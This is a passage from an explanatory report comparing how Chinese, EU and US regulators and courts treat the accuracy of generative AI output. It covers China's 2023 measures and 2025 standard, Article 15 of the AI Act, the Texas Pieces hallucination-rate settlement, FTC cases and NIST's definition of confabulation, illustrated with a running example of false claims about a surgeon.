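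To measure cumulative harm, researchers could pick a few false claims that a popular chatbot consistently makes and similar ones that it does not make. They could then track how common both sets are in repeated surveys and new web pages. If only the chatbot's claims became more common, that would be good evidence that it was spreading them. The researchers would still have to find out what people did because of their false beliefs.

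### Errors that someone happened to catch

One objection to judging errors only by the harm they do is that the company gets credit for precautions its users take. Suppose a chatbot gives two patients the same sentence, which falsely says that a tribunal found Dr Lund guilty. One phones the clinic and learns the truth, and the other cancels an operation. Judged by the result, the first answer was harmless, but only because the patient made a phone call.

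In court, a user's own checking can help the company whose model made the false statement. It helped when Liang caught the error about the campus, and when the journalist in *Walters* checked what the model had produced. A company with careful users could therefore keep producing false statements without being held liable, until a less careful user believed one.

The best reply is that we can judge risk before the event. The false verdict has an expected harm of €200 when the chatbot produces it, and a later phone call does not change that. It only means that this was one of the nine in ten cases with no loss. A tester can therefore rate an error as severe before it harms anyone, just as an inspector can fail a lift for a frayed cable before the cable snaps.

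Some legal rules already work this way. The Hangzhou court held that services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling must meet higher technical standards, and that companies must give conspicuous warnings when professional questions involve someone's safety or property. IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes Chinese judicial opinions under which courts should consider a system's potential risks, the precautions taken, and how far the parties could foresee and control the danger. All of these can be assessed before anyone gets hurt. In *Mata*, too, Castel fined the lawyers even though the court had caught the invented cases, partly because the lawyers defended those cases instead of promptly admitting the mistake.

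But judging risk in advance requires estimates of how many people will see a statement, believe it and act on it, and there is little evidence for most of these. In the example, lowering the estimated share of patients who act on the false verdict from 50% to 5% would cut the expected harm from €200 to €20. A company that made its own estimates would have a reason to choose the lower figure. After an injury, however, a court may overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

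An average can also hide severe harm to one person. If a piece of medical advice helps 9,999 people slightly and kills one, its expected harm might look small beside its benefits, but that would not justify the death to the person's family. Compensation therefore still has to depend on what happened. Liang had no loss for a court to compensate, however risky the chatbot was, while Moffatt had one even if most customers would have clicked on the link. For deciding how a company should prevent errors, though, the errors people caught are some of the most useful evidence, because they show what could go wrong before anyone is harmed.

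## Whether a rule can require accuracy without defining it

In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed that content from generative AI "shall be true and accurate". The final rules, issued three months later, only require companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Neither text defines accuracy, but the omission matters more in the draft. If a chatbot wrote that Dr Lund privately regrets her case, the regulator would have had to decide under the draft whether a statement that nobody can check is true and accurate. Under the final rules, the regulator can ask what the company did to stop its chatbot from making things up.

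A duty to produce accurate output needs the fullest definition, because someone has to judge each statement right or wrong. A duty to take reasonable steps needs only enough agreement to tell whether the steps help. The GDPR's accuracy principle combines these two duties, while the duty to minimise careless speech that Wachter and colleagues propose is mainly a duty to take reasonable steps. A duty to disclose how a company measured accuracy lets the company choose the definition, and a regulator checks whether it described its results honestly.

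### How China's rule changed

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), as translated by DigiChina, would have banned "false information" in the same list as incitement to separatism, and made companies responsible as the producers of whatever their chatbots generate. If a user reported a false statement, the company would have had to filter it and, within three months, retrain the model or find another way to stop it from recurring. Where no other law set a penalty, a company that refused to correct a serious problem would have risked a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

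Taken literally, this rule would have prohibited the wrong starting year for Dr Lund as well as the false verdict. Every chatbot makes some errors of this kind, so every company would have broken the rule, and the regulator would have had to choose which errors to pursue.

The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 July 2023. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes how the final measures weakened the draft. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data were accurate, but the final version only requires them to take effective steps to make the data more accurate. It also drops the draft's fine and excludes AI that companies do not offer to the public. It still prohibits "false and harmful information", which suggests that a falsehood must also be harmful to be prohibited.

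This change helped decide Liang's case about the university campus. According to CTILS, the Hangzhou court read the final measures as imposing a duty on the company's conduct, not requiring it to guarantee results. It thought checking every answer for accuracy was not technically feasible. The company showed that it had completed the government's security assessment and had several layers of safeguards. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, partly because generative AI has no standardised, stable quality metrics that anyone could inspect. The lack of an agreed measure of accuracy was therefore one reason the court did not hold the company to a stricter standard.

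A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 comes closer to a definition. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), it asks companies to make generated content conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". In Liu and colleagues' terms, this knowledge and perception are the reference. They don't help with Dr Lund's starting year, because there is no mainstream perception of it. Mainstream perception can also be wrong. For example, the false answer that Rosa Parks was the first to refuse to give up her bus seat fits mainstream perception better than the correct answer does.

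The standard also sets no maximum error rate for ordinary factual mistakes. An assessor checks accuracy by looking at whether the company's documents require improvements and whether its technical plans include measures to achieve them. A separate test requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of 31 safety risks. One of these is content "grossly inconsistent" with science or mainstream perception, but it applies only to services with higher safety needs, such as medical and financial information. Only 20 questions in the suggested bank of at least 2,000 need to cover this risk, so a medical chatbot could fail all 20 and lose about one percentage point.

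Another part of the standard could reduce accuracy. Models must answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content, and in one test they may refuse no more than 5% of acceptable questions. If "I don't know" counts as a refusal, these requirements would discourage the abstentions that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

CSET considers it unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. But the registration of public services, which the standard supports, continues. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports that the regulator announced 72 newly registered services in May 2026.

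### An "appropriate" level of accuracy in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must also declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* warns engineers that the article doesn't define accuracy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage from the Act, says the right level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The recital also mentions EU laws on weighing and measuring instruments. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a known weight, but has no comparable standard for testing an answer to "Is Dr Lund a good surgeon?"

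Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that evaluates job applicants and summarises their records. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 would probably apply. The provider declares that 98% of the claims in the tool's summaries are correct. The tool writes that a tribunal found Dr Lund guilty, and the hospital rejects her application.

This error does not show that the provider broke the law, because a tool that gets 98% of claims right still makes mistakes, and 98% may be an appropriate level. The provider could also have chosen a less flattering metric, the share of summaries with at least one false claim. If errors are independent, that share would be about 18% for summaries with ten claims. Dr Lund might never see either figure, because the instructions go to the hospital.

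If a patient asked an ordinary chatbot about Dr Lund and got the same false verdict, Article 15 would not apply. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends, as shown by its instructions and marketing. Companies do not usually sell general chatbots for hiring or diagnosis. The Act gives these companies other duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, but no general duty to make answers accurate. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a recruitment tool could itself become the provider and take on the accuracy duty in Article 15.

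### Who sets the metrics, and when

For now, providers choose their own metrics. Article 15 requires the Commission only to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. More detailed rules are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements the standard covers.

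No standard listed under the Act yet covers accuracy. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first listed standard in October 2026, but it deals with quality management. DIN, the German standards body, expects a draft on accuracy and robustness together in January 2027, according to its project page for part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. It also says that a separate project on accuracy alone began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The same terms may therefore have to cover both a credit score and a summary of a surgeon's career.

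When a law doesn't define "appropriate", the people who write the standards supply much of its meaning. Their work is hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU was able to pass the law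 without defining accuracy, but was reluctant to make companies follow it before the standards supplied the details.

### The Pieces settlement

A Texas regulator acted on an accuracy claim without any law about AI accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or under one in 100,000.

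The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Paxton relied on the Texas law against deceptive trade practices, which applies to misleading advertising of any kind. A court using that law can ask what a hospital would have understood from the advertisement and whether that was true, without needing a general definition of hallucination.

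Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It settled in September 2024, so no court decided who was right, and it paid no fine. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either explain clearly what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must not mislead people about its products' accuracy or how it tested them. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses, including the risk that a wrong output could injure a patient.

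To see why the explanation matters, suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, each with 30 claims. A rate of one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean one every hundred days on average, while one per 100,000 claims would mean one about every three days. "Severe" also needs explaining, since a company might count an invented allergy but not a wrong admission date.

A hospital would also want to know how many summaries the company had checked. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 and find no severe hallucinations. A company that had checked 2,000 and found none could claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about one in 670.

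The settlement requires Pieces to be honest about its product's accuracy but doesn't set a minimum, so a company under the same terms could sell an inaccurate product if it clearly explained how inaccurate it was. Hospitals can at least compare products and refuse to buy one, but their patients usually don't have that choice.

### Other cases about accuracy claims

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had built the tool for academic writing, and that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. The final order, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. A rule against deception can thus require a company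 to test its product on the kind of text its customers will use, without defining accuracy in general.

DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order that included a $193,000 payment.

Italy's competition authority looked at missing warnings rather than exaggerated claims. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. By January 2026 it had closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. This remedy is weaker than the one in Texas, because users who read that answers may be false still don't know how often they are.

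### What NIST means by "confabulation"

A company that has to explain its hallucination rate could borrow an official definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one in 2024 in its *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary guide to managing risks. NIST prefers the word "confabulation" and notes that some commenters on the draft objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. But "confabulation" has the same problem, since doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections.

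NIST's definition of confabulation covers false or erroneous content that a system presents confidently. It also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the system said earlier in the same conversation. Many researchers treat these as separate kinds of error. A summary that corrects the wrong year on the clinic's web page diverges from its input, so it could count as a confabulation even though it is true.

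The word "confidently" matters too, because "Dr Lund joined in 2015" is a confabulation, but "Dr Lund may have joined in 2015" might not be. The definition is less clear about the claim of her private regret, because nobody can show that it is erroneous. It also doesn't settle whether to count claims or whole answers, or how to weigh a wrong verdict against a wrong year. These gaps aren't a serious fault in a guide meant to get companies to look for a type of risk, but two companies could both use NIST's definition and publish rates that nobody could compare.

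### Three difficult statements

The three duties give different results for the false statements about Dr Lund and for the statement nobody can check. In the table, the wrong year is the example of a harmless falsehood.

| Duty | "Guilty" instead of "not guilty" | "She privately regrets the case" | 2015 instead of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce accurate output | Breach | Depends on whether unsupported claims count as inaccurate | Breach, unless the rule requires harm |
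| Take reasonable steps | Breach if the company neglected precautions that were reasonable | Breach if the company did little to discourage unsupported claims | Probably no breach |
| Disclose how accuracy was measured | No breach if the published figures are honest | No breach if the company explains how it counts such claims | No breach if the published figures are honest |

The main argument for a duty to produce accurate output is that only such a duty makes the false verdict a breach by itself. Dr Lund would not have to find out how the company trained or tested its chatbot, which she could hardly do from outside. But the wrong year would also be a breach, so the rule needs a threshold for harm. It also needs a provision for claims that nobody can check, and lawmakers who add both will have written most of a definition of accuracy.

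A duty to take reasonable steps works better for harmless errors, because a regulator can ask whether preventing them was worth the cost. It might be reasonable to expect a company to have its chatbot search for a source before accusing anyone of malpractice, but not before giving every date. The duty's weakness, as in *Walters*, is that "reasonable" tends to mean whatever the industry already does. The Hangzhou court expected reliability at the average market level, so if every company's chatbot invented verdicts equally often, the court might find no company at fault.

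Disclosure is most useful for the claim about Dr Lund's regret. The answer about her scored 20%, 33% or 60% depending on how the tester counted uncheckable claims, and a company that explained its counting rule would show readers which figure they were getting. Disclosure helps Dr Lund least, because an honest report that 2% of claims are false won't bring back a patient who read a false one about her.

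### The case for leaving the term open

What counts as accurate depends on the use, and lawmakers can't foresee every use. A fixed definition strict enough for drug doses would make it hard to offer a chatbot for inventing stories. An open term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" lets a court look at what the company offered and what the user relied on, as the Canadian tribunal did in Moffatt's case against Air Canada. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that courts should consider how the content could affect users' rights when judging whether a company took enough care.

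Methods of measurement also go out of date. If a law written in 2023 had required a certain score on a particular benchmark, companies might now have to train their models to give outdated answers, such as that China has the world's largest population. Developers also improve whatever a rule measures. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that EU law already encourages companies to make their output look correct while overlooking deeper harms, and a single legal metric would probably strengthen that incentive.

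These are good reasons not to put a formula in a statute, but less convincing reasons to leave everything to the courts, which can only decide the cases that people bring. More than two years after noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT, there is still no ruling on it. Meanwhile, even careful companies don't know how much testing is enough, which gives careless ones an excuse for doing too little.

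### The case for fixing it by sector

Many of the hard questions have workable answers within a single sector. A pharmacy regulator could require a chatbot's doses to match an official list of medicines, count any answer with a wrong dose as a failure, and treat a dose not on the list as unsupported. An airline regulator could check a chatbot's answers against the airline's own fares and refund rules. Both sectors have an agreed reference, and people in each field largely agree about which errors are dangerous.

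Lawmakers and courts are already moving in this direction. China's standard applies its test for gross inaccuracy only to sensitive services, and the Hangzhou court expects more of chatbots for healthcare and counselling. The EU's 2026 amendments move AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the law on machinery. They also let the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, where other product laws give at least the same protection.

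Sector rules are difficult to rely on because people take questions from every sector to the same general chatbot. A strict rule for medical software might improve a product that a few hospitals use, while millions of patients keep asking a chatbot that the rule doesn't cover. Sector rules could make this worse if the cost of compliance drove specialised products off the market and left patients with the general ones.

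A regulator could avoid some of this by tying the rule to the subject of the question instead of the type of product. It could require any widely used chatbot to pass a test on medicine doses, whatever the company says the chatbot is for. This is technically possible, since OpenAI already reports errors on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts separately from the rest. The regulator would still have to decide where each subject ends. For example, a patient may use the answer to "Who is Dr Lund?" to choose a surgeon, even though the question is not obviously medical.
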